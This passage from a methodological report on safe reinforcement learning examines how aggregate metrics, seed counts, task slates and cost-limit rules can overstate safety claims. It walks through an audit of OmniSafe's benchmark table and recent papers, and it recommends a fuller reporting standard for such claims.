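The ratio of return to cost also improves when a policy reduces a cost that is already within the limit, although the constrained problem doesn't require this. Suppose one policy has a return of 0.8 and a normalised cost of 0.8, and another has a return of 0.3 and a cost of 0.2. Both are within the limit, so the first is better because its return is higher, but its ratio is 1.0 and the second policy's is 1.5. A nearly motionless robot with a return of 0.02 and a cost of 0.01 would have a ratio of 2, higher than either.

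The ratio of return to cost is even more misleading when returns are negative. With a return of −0.1, a policy scores −0.2 at a cost of 0.5 and −0.05 at a cost of 2, so the more harmful policy gets the higher score. The ratio is undefined when the cost is zero.

The ratio does detect methods that far exceed the cost limit, as unconstrained PPO scores only about 0.05 on the same ten tasks. But it is least reliable among methods whose costs are near or below the limit, which are the ones researchers usually want to compare.

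### Alternatives to the average

Here, c is a method's normalised cost in an environment, r is its normalised return, and n is the number of environments. The table below applies several aggregates to the scores that Ji and colleagues published for three methods on their 20 navigation tasks.

| Aggregate | Formula | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | sum of c / n | 0.84 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
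| Return-to-cost ratio | sum of r / sum of c | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Clipped excess | sum of max(0, c − 1) / n | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Environments within the limit | number with c ≤ 1 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Worst excess | max(0, largest c − 1) | 1.56 | 1.77 | 3.01 |
| Return counted only within the limit | sum of r where c ≤ 1 / n | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

PPO-Lagrangian is the safest of the three by every measure of cost, but the ratio puts it last.

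Averaging clipped excess prevents environments under the limit from offsetting those over it, but the average still combines how often a method violates the limit with how much it does so. PPO-Lagrangian's 0.23 could come from exceeding the limit by 23% in every environment, or from reaching about five and a half times the limit in one environment and staying within it in the rest. Adding easy environments also lowers the average.

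When there are several runs, the clipped excess depends on whether the runs are averaged before or after clipping. If three runs have normalised costs of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.3, their mean is 0.9 and the clipped excess is zero. Clipping each run first and then averaging gives 0.43. The figures in the table are calculated from averages over seeds, so clipping each run first could give a higher excess but not a lower one.

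Counting the environments within the limit is easier to understand and doesn't let one extreme result dominate, but it ignores the size of violations. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both pass on eight tasks, but CPO's total excess is about 60% larger. The count can also miss a violation by one seed when low costs from the others bring down the average. For example, the three runs with costs of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.3 would count as a pass.

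The share of runs within the limit avoids that problem:

runs with c ≤ 1 / all runs made.

The percentage of runs within the limit, pooled across all environments, describes the risk to someone who trains the method once. But pooling can hide an environment where every run fails. With five runs in each of 12 environments, a method could fail every time in one environment and still have 92% of its runs within the limit. A paper should therefore report which environments the failures occurred in.

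Worst excess is the hardest aggregate to dilute because adding easy environments can't lower it. It should be computed from individual runs if they are available. However, it tends to grow with the number of runs. If 5% of a method's runs go badly wrong, three runs have a 14% chance of including at least one such failure, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. More thorough testing can therefore make a method look worse, so the comparison needs equal numbers of runs.

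Counting return only where the limit holds gives no credit for reckless success and little for inactivity. *SB-TRPO* (December 2025) applies the idea to single episodes under a limit of zero. For N episodes, where episode i has return Rᵢ and cost Cᵢ, it defines

safe reward = (sum of Rᵢ over episodes with Cᵢ = 0) / N,

and reports it beside the share of episodes with no cost, which it calls safety probability.

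A dangerous policy can have a high safe reward. On Point's level-2 goal task, FOCOPS has the highest safe reward of 11 methods, at 2.2, but only 34% of its episodes are safe. The new method has a safe reward of 1.6, and 68% of its episodes are safe. FOCOPS scores higher because its safe episodes earn far more, and because a very unsafe episode lowers the score no more than one in which the robot stands still.

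The formula also fails when returns are negative, because replacing an unsafe episode's negative return with zero raises the average. PID-Lagrangian had a mean return of −2.3 on the same task but a safe reward of −1.8.

### Comparing without a single score

A Pareto comparison keeps safety and return separate, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how much return a violation is worth. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one, but this rule often leaves most methods unranked. On the same goal task, six of the 11 methods are undominated in safe reward and safety probability. C-TRPO is one of them because it has the highest safety probability, even though it has the lowest safe reward of all 11.

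The result also depends on which two measures are used. In the navigation table, CPO has slightly higher average return than TRPO-Lagrangian but also more clipped excess, so neither dominates the other. If return counts only within the limit, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates CPO.

*SB-TRPO* prints dominated pairs in grey. It highlights the best safe reward only among methods with at least 50% safe episodes, and the best safety probability only among methods with a positive safe reward. These rules exclude both FOCOPS and C-TRPO from the highlights on the goal task.

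The 50% threshold is generous for a paper about constraints that an agent should never break. Raising it to 70% would disqualify the new method on the level-2 goal tasks for Point and Car, where 68% and 66% of its episodes were safe. TRPO-Lagrangian would then have the best safe reward on both, though with scores of 0.09 and 0.23 it achieved very little. *SB-TRPO* also reports ordinary returns and costs, so readers can apply a different threshold.

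*CRAX* counts wins instead. A method wins an environment if it has the highest return among the methods whose cost is below 25. With eight environments at three difficulty levels, there are 24 wins to share. Four of the eight methods show how wins and safety can diverge:

| Method | Wins | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 6 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
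| PPO, unconstrained | 2 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

P3O has the most wins even though it exceeds the limit in seven cases, because a violation only rules out a win in that environment. The number of wins also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. PPO's two wins came in environments where the limit hardly restricts even an agent that ignores cost.

The second column counts a result as a failure even when it barely exceeds the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian's only failure was a cost of 25.3, and one of P3O's failures was 25.2. *CRAX* publishes both columns alongside the actual costs, so readers can see both problems.

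*DexDICE* (November 2026) reports a similar pair of counts. Its method meets the limit on 31 of 38 tasks and has the highest return among the safe methods on 19. DemoDICE-S meets the limit on 32 tasks but has the highest return on only nine. Reporting only how often each method meets the limit would favour DemoDICE-S, while reporting only the highest returns would hide the new method's seven failures. Methods within one standard error of each other are counted as tied, so the highest-return counts add up to more than the number of tasks. *DexDICE* judges each task by the mean over five seeds, so some of the 31 passes could include individual runs that exceeded the limit.

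### The minimum honest claim

No single aggregate covers frequency, severity and usefulness, but three together come close. The number of runs within the limit shows how often the method works, the worst run shows how badly it can fail, and the return shows whether it does the task. Readers also need to know what the researcher measured and under what conditions. A safety claim that covers several environments should therefore state:

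- the measure of safety, and the number of test episodes for each policy;
- the cost limit, in raw units;
- the slate of environments, with every exclusion and its reason;
- the number of runs within the limit out of the number made, and where the others failed;
- the cost of the worst run;
- the return, with its reference, both overall and for the runs within the limit;
- the tuning and training budget of each method.

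Here is an invented example of an overstated claim:

> Method M is safe on Safety-Gymnasium. Its average cost is 28% below the limit, and it keeps 58% of PPO's return.

The corrected version might read:

> We tested Method M on 12 Safety-Gymnasium tasks: the eight level-1 navigation tasks for Point and Car, and four speed-limit tasks. The limit was a mean cost of 25 per episode, measured over 100 new episodes per policy. We did five runs per task, and 52 of the 60 runs met the limit. All five runs failed on CarButton1, two failed on PointButton1 and one failed on Swimmer. The worst run had a mean cost of 71. Return averaged 58% of PPO's overall and 55% in the runs that met the limit. We decided before the first run to leave out the other robots and tasks to save compute. Every method, including PPO, had 20 tuning runs on separate seeds and 10 million steps per final run.

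Both versions could describe the same experiment. The second shows that the method failed consistently on one task and that the safety claim doesn't cover the whole suite. It also lets readers judge each task separately, which matters because 60 runs over 12 tasks are not 60 repetitions of one experiment, and five runs without a failure on a task are still compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

An abstract can use a shorter form: "Method M met the cost limit in 52 of 60 runs on 12 tasks, and its worst run reached 2.8 times the limit."

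### An example of fuller reporting

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, June 2026) reports results that come close to this standard. Its method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy that can return a vehicle to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. It then trains the main policy with a final layer that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest one that still lets the backup policy return the vehicle to that region.

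The tests used two simulated tasks in which following the target path exactly would break the safety rule. In the first, a wheeled vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of a lane, but its target path swings out to 2.5 metres. In the second, a quadrotor's target path is a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above the permitted ceiling.

Yun and colleagues trained eight methods with ten seeds each and tested every policy for 1,000 episodes, which gives 10,000 episodes per method and task. Some of the results were:

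| Task and method | Position error (m) | Safe episodes | Interquartile mean of safety per run | Worst violation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.03 |
| Lane, CPO | 2.51 | 64.2% | 73.7% | 76.94 |
| Lane, PS2-RL | 0.53 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Quadrotor, SAC with a high penalty | 1.14 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.004 |
| Quadrotor, CPO | 10.62 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 2.41 |
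| Quadrotor, PS2-RL | 0.59 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Readers need each column to correct impressions they could get from the others. In the lane task, SAC-Lagrangian matches PS2-RL on position error but leaves the safe area in 70% of episodes. CPO is safe about twice as often as SAC-Lagrangian, but its worst violation took the vehicle 77 metres outside the permitted lane. On the quadrotor task, the penalty method's few violations were at most four millimetres, which a reader couldn't learn from either percentage.

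The total share of safe episodes is also a useful check on the interquartile mean. For CPO on the quadrotor, the interquartile mean is 83.3%, with a 95% interval from 33.3% to 100%, but the total share is 70.0%.

The training budget is also unusually clear. On a single GPU, PS2-RL's backup policy took 14 minutes to train for the lane task and its main policy took 4.35 hours. For the quadrotor task, they took 40 minutes and 12.75 hours, respectively. Yun and colleagues also tested where the safety came from. Removing the final layer after training reduced safety on the quadrotor task to 0%, while adding it only after training gave 100% safety but 41–45% worse tracking.

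The main tables summarise the ten runs without listing them, so readers can't tell how many of CPO's policies were completely safe. The comparison also covers only two tasks. PS2-RL uses a known model of how the vehicle moves, which CPO doesn't need, so the comparison doesn't show that PS2-RL would be safer where no such model exists.

The perfect score is stronger evidence of safety here than it would be for most methods, because Yun and colleagues also prove that their method stays safe if the model is correct, the controller acts fast enough and the vehicle starts somewhere the backup policy can recover from. Ten clean runs alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. With the proof, the experiment mainly checks whether the implementation matches it.

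### Compute and page limits

Most of the numbers this claim requires come from runs researchers have already made, so supporting it takes less extra work than some will expect. Liu and colleagues had to calculate 135 results to get BC-Safe's average, and counting how many of them fall within the limit would take seconds.

Running more seeds takes more compute, but the first few narrow the confidence interval the most. *CRAX* trained every method 20 times on its eight easiest tasks and measured how far the 95% confidence interval extended either side of the mean final score. This distance was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. Using only a few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to have similar scores.

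Faster simulators make larger experiments more practical. *CRAX* completes its full evaluation in two weeks on one graphics processor, and estimates that an equivalent evaluation on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. Researchers whose tasks exist only in a slow simulator or on a real robot don't get this benefit, but they can still make an honest claim about three environments and five seeds, as long as they state both in the claim.

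Page limits are a weaker objection. Ji and colleagues fit 468 scores into one table, covering nine methods on 26 tasks. Adding the number of runs within the limit to each cell, such as "4/5", would make the table denser but not longer. If that is too much, the main text can give one row per method with the number of runs within the limit, the worst run and the return. An appendix or data file can then list the cost of every run.

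Authors may also worry that "52 of 60 runs" will look bad next to a competitor's reassuring average. They can report the conventional average too, so that referees can compare both methods on the same measure. Reporting the run count may even help them, because a competitor with the same average could have failed in twice as many runs.

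## Auditing a published results table

A referee rarely sees the training runs behind a paper, but the results table is often enough to test its safety claims. A practical procedure is:

1. Find the claim. Copy the sentence word for word, and note which methods, tasks, cost limit and measure it covers.
2. Rebuild the claimed figure from the individual cells.
3. Change one reporting choice at a time, such as the slate or the limit, and restore the original before trying the next.
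4. Record every verdict that flips and every verdict that doesn't.
5. List what the table leaves open, and ask the authors for it.

A referee should change one reporting choice at a time, because if two change together, nobody can tell which one mattered. The referee should also list the changes before calculating anything, since someone who tries enough combinations can overturn almost any verdict. Authors can likewise find a combination that passes by trying enough of them.

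### Rebuilding a claim from the cells

OmniSafe's benchmark page suits this audit because it gives raw returns and costs for 16 safe methods on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. Six of the tasks are speed-limit tasks. The other eight are navigation tasks, in which the Point and Car robots each attempt Goal and Button at two levels of difficulty.

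OmniSafe presents the results as evidence of its code's "high reliability" and doesn't claim that any method is safe overall. But a later paper could easily use the table to make such a claim, for example that CPO keeps its average cost within the limit on Safety-Gymnasium.

The figures below are calculated from the published costs, and a cost of exactly 25 counts as a pass. Saute methods show the agent how much of its cost allowance is left, and Simmer methods also vary the allowance during training. Early-termination methods cut episodes short.

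| Method | Speed-limit tasks passed | Navigation tasks passed | Mean cost, all 14 | Mean cost without Button | Mean cost, navigation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 40.1 |
| PCPO | 6 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 42.8 |
| CUP | 6 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 50.8 | 34.1 | 78.6 |
| FOCOPS | 5 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 24.9 | 21.5 | 33.7 |
| P3O | 4 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 45.2 | 42.1 | 50.3 |
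| RCPO | 6 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 24.6 | 18.8 | 33.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 24.1 | 17.9 | 32.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 26.2 | 25.2 | 28.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 6 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 22.1 | 19.7 | 30.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian with PID | 6 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 19.6 | 17.4 | 24.0 |
| PPO-Saute | 6 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 21.4 | 16.6 | 26.2 |
| TRPO-Saute | 6 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 26.4 |
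| PPO-Simmer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 25.8 |
| TRPO-Simmer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| PPO, early termination | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 16.2 | 12.7 | 23.8 |
| TRPO, early termination | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

The claim about CPO is false, because its mean cost over all 14 tasks is 28.1. Leaving out the four Button tasks would lower the mean to 21.8 and make the claim true. It would also move PCPO from unsafe to safe. Omitting a robot had a similar effect on Safety Gym's averages, but CPO remained unsafe and only the size of its violation changed.

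The mix of tasks matters even more. Eleven of the 16 methods meet the cost limit on average over all 14 tasks, but only four do on average over the navigation tasks. The speed-limit tasks are much easier, with 91 of 96 results within the cost limit, compared with 53 of 128 for navigation. Their low costs offset the navigation violations in the overall average. FOCOPS and CPO each meet the limit on six tasks, but only FOCOPS meets it on average.

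### Changing one choice at a time

The next table follows CPO through several changes, each made to the original calculation.

| Change | CPO's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean over 14 tasks) | 28.1 | Over the limit |
| Omit all four Button tasks | 21.8 | Within |
| Omit only the two level-2 Button tasks | 24.7 | Within |
| Raise the limit to 30 | 28.1 | Within |
| Lower the limit to 20 | 28.1 | Over |
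| Report the worst task | 48.9 | Over |
| Count tasks within the limit | 6 of 14 | Fails on most |
| Average the normalised violation | 0.09 | No pass mark |

Omitting the two Button tasks would reverse the verdict, and their moving obstacles would provide a plausible reason for leaving them out. The verdict at a limit of 30 is for an agent trained with a limit of 25.

The last row uses Safety Gym's formula, with OmniSafe's PPO results as the reference. A researcher could truthfully write in an abstract that CPO removes 91% of PPO's excess cost on average, even though CPO exceeds the limit on more than half of the tasks.

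The result changes much less with the choice of limit when the two groups of tasks are separated. CPO passes all six speed-limit tasks at a limit of 25 and five at 20, and it fails all eight navigation tasks at either limit. The audit therefore supports the narrower claim that CPO met the limit on speed-limit tasks but not on navigation tasks, a difference that a single average would hide.

### When a cost of exactly 25 counts as safe

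PPO with early termination passes all eight navigation tasks if a cost of exactly 25 counts as a pass, but only three if the cost must be below 25. The same is true of the TRPO version. For each method, five of the eight published costs are exactly 25.00, with a spread of 0.00.

Ending every episode as soon as its cost reaches the limit would produce this pattern. Suppose a robot incurs one unit of cost for each step in a hazard, and the simulator stops the episode at the 25th unit. No episode's cost can then exceed 25, so the average can equal 25.00 only if every test episode reached the limit, which also makes the spread zero.

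Published pass rules differ on whether a cost equal to the limit counts as safe. The usual mathematical constraint, C(π) ≤ d, allows equality, while *CRAX* counts a win only if the cost is below 25. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also requires a normalised cost below 1, but adds 0.1 to the limit before dividing. If the lowest cost in the data is zero, a cost of 25 under a limit of 25 becomes 25/25.1 = 0.996 and passes. Ten of OmniSafe's verdicts would depend on this added constant, which is meant to prevent division by zero.

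Neither rule accounts for the simulator keeping the cost down by ending the episode, while the policy may do little to help. In nine of the ten cells with a cost of 25.00, the early-termination agent also has a higher return than any of the other 14 safe methods. It appears to earn reward quickly until it uses up its allowance and the simulator ends the episode. If that takes 250 steps, it incurs cost at a rate of 100 per 1,000 steps, four times the usual allowance. The table doesn't include episode lengths, so a referee would have to ask for them.

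The stop may be reasonable on a real robot that can halt safely after a fixed amount of harm. It also gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average, because no episode can exceed 25. But the same stop would limit any policy to 25, including one trained with unconstrained PPO, so a fair comparison would apply it to every method or to none.

### What the ± figures measure

Each cost in OmniSafe's table has a ± figure that the caption doesn't define, which limits what a referee can conclude from it. Another table on the same page compares unconstrained algorithms across libraries and gives means and standard deviations from ten evaluations over several seeds. An example script lists five seeds, but only for the speed-limit tasks.

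PPO-Simmer's cost on PointGoal2 is 12.36 ± 43.39, so the spread is 3.5 times the mean. That ratio can't exceed √n for n non-negative costs, so the spread must have been computed from at least 13 values, not from five or ten run averages.

The decimals also suggest how many episodes each cost averages. For the first eight methods that OmniSafe lists, from RCPO to CPO, all 64 navigation costs are multiples of 0.02, as averages of 50 whole numbers always are. A set of 64 arbitrary costs would almost never fit this pattern. Among the other eight methods, 12 of the 64 navigation costs don't fit it, but all 12 are consistent with averages of 30 whole numbers. The most likely explanation is that each run had ten test episodes, and that most cells average five runs while some average three. The ± figure would then be the spread of individual episode costs, pooled over all the runs.

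That rules out the earlier method of spotting failed runs from a mean and standard deviation, which needs the spread between runs. But a referee can still set an upper bound on the uncertainty. In the worst case, all the variation comes from differences between the five runs, and the standard error of the mean is the ± figure divided by √5. A cautious test then calls a pass secure only if

mean cost + 2 × (± figure) / √5 ≤ 25.

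For example, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on PointGoal1 is 22.98 ± 8.45. The sum is 22.98 + 7.56 = 30.5, so this pass is fragile. A fragile pass may still be genuine, because the test assumes the worst about where the spread comes from.

### Which passes are secure

Excluding the early-termination methods, the remaining 14 methods have 37 passes on navigation tasks, nine of which are secure. These nine stay secure even if every cell that could come from three runs is treated as a three-run result. Seven are from Saute or Simmer methods on Button tasks, and the other two are from PPO-Lagrangian with PID. The highest return among the nine is 0.13 and the other eight are negative, so every secure navigation pass comes from a robot that doesn't do its task.

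Some navigation results in OmniSafe's table combine a reported cost within the limit with a useful return. TRPO-Lagrangian with PID, for instance, has a return of 19.2 on PointGoal1 at a cost of 21.4. But the published spreads leave open whether its true mean cost is within the limit. The averages don't show this uncertainty, which is the most important result of the audit.

The same test should also apply to failures. Four of CPO's eight navigation failures (CarGoal1, CarGoal2, PointButton1 and PointButton2) remain above 25 after subtracting two standard errors. Four of its six speed-limit passes are secure, while those on Swimmer and Walker2d are fragile. The evidence is therefore clear on eight of CPO's 14 tasks.

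A single run may decide whether a method passes overall. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on the humanoid task is 59.56 ± 117.37, close to what five runs would give if one had a cost of about 300 and the others had none. If the cost on that task were zero, the method's average over all 14 tasks would fall from 26.2 to 21.9, and it would pass. A referee should ask whether there was such a run, but nobody should remove it just because the method would then pass.

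The table doesn't show how many runs met the limit, how much harm the agents did in training, or how the settings were chosen. OmniSafe says it provides its default settings, raw data and training logs, so a referee could probably answer some of these questions with enough effort. The page also has training curves for the Saute methods on four Circle tasks, which are missing from the table.

### Eight recent papers

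The next table applies the same checks to eight papers from 2025 and 2026 to show how much reporting varies. The papers came from searches for recent experiments, and most were chosen because they disclose enough to compare. They are not a random sample, and eight papers are far too few to estimate how common any practice is.

Two of these papers are new to this report. Guo and colleagues propose an offline method that stays close to the behaviour in its dataset. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict how many steps the agent is from danger, and add this prediction to the agent's observations. The FOCAL paper is the November 2026 work on offline methods, and the row for Tetteh and Fleming covers the main comparison in their October 2026 study. A dash marks a detail not recorded for this comparison, though the paper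 may well include it.

| Paper | Seeds | Tasks in main results | Cost limit | Scores | Tuning, budget and source of rival results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mani and colleagues | 5 | 4 | 0.1, 1 or 10 | Raw | Reran rivals, mostly with library defaults; own settings vary by task |
| Guo and colleagues | Not stated with the results | 4 | 10 | Return by range in dataset, cost by limit | 2,050 updates for own method, 100,000 to 300,000 for rivals |
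| *SB-TRPO* | 5 | 7 or 8, depending on version | 0 | Raw | Reran rivals with library defaults; small search for own new setting; 20 million steps each |
| *SGPC* | – | 8 | 5, 15 and 25 | Raw | Reran rivals for the same 1 or 3 million steps |
| *CRAX* | 10 | 24 | 25 | Raw | Ran every method for 500 million steps |
| FOCAL paper | 3 | 26 | 5 or 10 | Return by range in dataset, cost by limit | – |
| Yun and colleagues | 10 | 2 | No violation allowed | Raw, in metres | Trained all eight methods; training hours given for own method |
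| Tetteh and Fleming | 1 to 4 | 3 | 25 | Raw | Ran five standard algorithms, on nine of 15 combinations with tasks |

Only two of the eight papers use ten seeds for every method. Three of the eight include PointGoal1, but Mani and colleagues set its limit at 10, while the other two papers set it at 25. A reader could therefore pool few of the results.

Library defaults also have different effects in different papers. *SB-TRPO* runs its rivals with a limit of zero but keeps the default starting penalty of 0.001 for the Lagrangian methods. The paper explains that the penalty can only increase under a zero limit, so results are highly sensitive to its starting value. A referee could reasonably ask for results with a few other starting values before accepting that the Lagrangian methods do badly.

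The main table of *SB-TRPO* has eight tasks in one version of the paper and seven in another. The seven-task version leaves out the Point robot's Button task, on which the new method is least safe. It discusses that task only in an appendix, which shows that longer training helps.

Guo and colleagues describe extensive experiments on Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, but their main results table covers only four speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They also list 2,050 as the total number of updates, although the method first trains a diffusion model to imitate the data and then trains several networks to predict reward and cost. A referee should ask whether the total includes all of this training.

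### A percentage that doesn't match its column

Mani and colleagues' results show why recalculating a reported figure comes so early in the procedure. They compare CPO with and without their safety predictions on PointGoal1, using three kinds of sensor, and report the percentage change in cost rate. The last two columns below are recalculated from the published cost rates.

| Sensor | CPO | CPO with predictions | Reported change | Change in cost rate | Change in excess over the limit |
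|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.0161 | 0.0149 | −19.67% | −7% | −20% |
| Depth camera | 0.0191 | 0.0166 | −27.47% | −13% | −27% |
| Colour camera | 0.0200 | 0.0170 | −30.01% | −15% | −30% |

The reported percentages match the change in how far the cost rate exceeds 0.01, the rate that a limit of 10 allows over 1,000 steps, rather than the change in the cost rate itself. With lidar, for example, the excess falls from 0.0061 to 0.0049, a drop of 19.67%. This is a legitimate measure, and the caption does mention constraint violations, but the column appears under the heading of cost rate. A reader who took the heading literally would think the method reduced the cost rate two to three times as much as it did.

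The raw values also show whether the methods met the cost limit, which the percentages do not. In the paper's main table, the cost rates on the two Safety Gym tasks range from 0.0104 to 0.0164, so every method averaged more than the permitted cost over training, with or without the predictions.

### An audit of a whole field

Checking one table is much easier than checking whether a field has made progress. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) tried to check the progress of offline multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to cooperate from recorded data. They measured reward, not safety, but much of their method would transfer to safety results.

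They started with five papers from leading venues and tabulated what each had done. All five compared their new method with a multi-agent version of conservative Q-learning, a well-known algorithm, but they built that version in markedly different ways and often gave few details. The papers used StarCraft combat tasks most, but no StarCraft scenario appeared in all five. Four papers used five seeds, and one didn't report the number.

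Formanek and colleagues then showed that these differences affect results. They built two plausible versions of the multi-agent algorithm and found that each beat the other on some scenarios. In another experiment, they compared two methods and found that the one performing better after 25,000 training steps had fallen behind by 50,000.

The main part of the audit was a new comparison:

1. They obtained the original datasets wherever they could, and copied the environment settings that went with them.
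2. They trained four simple baselines, with ten seeds each, and kept the settings fixed across the scenarios in each environment.
3. They took the results of the published methods directly from the papers.
4. They compared their better baseline on each dataset with the best published result, using a statistical test.

The simple baselines matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. This is strong evidence that many of the newer methods had not improved on simpler ones, but "matched" includes cases where the difference was not statistically significant, and a test with five or ten seeds per method could easily miss a real difference. The new comparison covers only three of the five papers, because one paper's download link was broken and another's 62 datasets failed to download.

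Formanek and colleagues released their code, their raw results and the datasets in a common format, along with guidelines for later papers. They recommend ten seeds, the same training budget for every algorithm, and several scenarios in each of at least two or three environments. They also ask authors to share code for both their baselines and the new method. The whole set of experiments would take about 20 days on one laptop-class graphics processor.

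### What an audit of safe reinforcement learning would need

A limited search found no comparable audit of safe reinforcement learning papers. The closest work it found is *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), which examines a leaderboard for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The paper found that a fault in one revision of the scoring code linked the measured safety cost to task success, and it traced exposure to the fault across 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries. It audits how safety is measured but doesn't cover how researchers choose seeds, tasks or limits.

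A full audit of safe reinforcement learning could begin as Formanek and colleagues did, but with a stricter rule for choosing papers, such as including every safe reinforcement learning paper at two named conferences in one year. It would then record the same details for each paper as the table of eight papers above, and apply the same list of changes to each main claim. This would count how many safety claims depend on a single reporting choice, which nobody can currently estimate.

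The new runs should include simple methods that authors tend to neglect. PPO-Lagrangian trained to a stricter limit than the one used in testing is an obvious candidate because it did well on Hopper in Tetteh and Fleming's study. For offline methods, imitating the safe episodes would serve the same purpose. The auditors would also need to publish the cost of every run, because readers can't tell from copied averages how often a method fails.

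Offline methods would be the easiest place to start, since DSRL's datasets are public and most papers already use them. Chemingui and colleagues report 20 minutes per run for their method. At that rate, training one method with ten seeds on all 38 tasks would take about five days on a single graphics processor.

### Poor disclosure and intent to mislead

An audit can show that a claim depends on an undisclosed choice, but not why somebody made it. Most of the problems in this section have ordinary explanations. OmniSafe's undefined ± figures don't favour any particular method. Mani and colleagues print the raw cost rates beside the percentages, so a reader can tell that the heading is wrong.

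A choice made before the results existed, or one that hurts the authors' own method, is unlikely to be an attempt to mislead. Suspicion is more reasonable if authors change a limit or drop a task after seeing the results, always in their own favour, and then withhold the original figures when a referee asks for them. Even then, the pattern could come from checking only disappointing results for errors.

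A referee can usually avoid the question of motive by asking for a number instead of an explanation. A request such as "Please report CPO's average with the Button tasks included" is not an accusation, and the authors can answer it from runs they already have. If the new average changes the conclusion, they need to correct the claim, whatever their reasons for leaving the tasks out.
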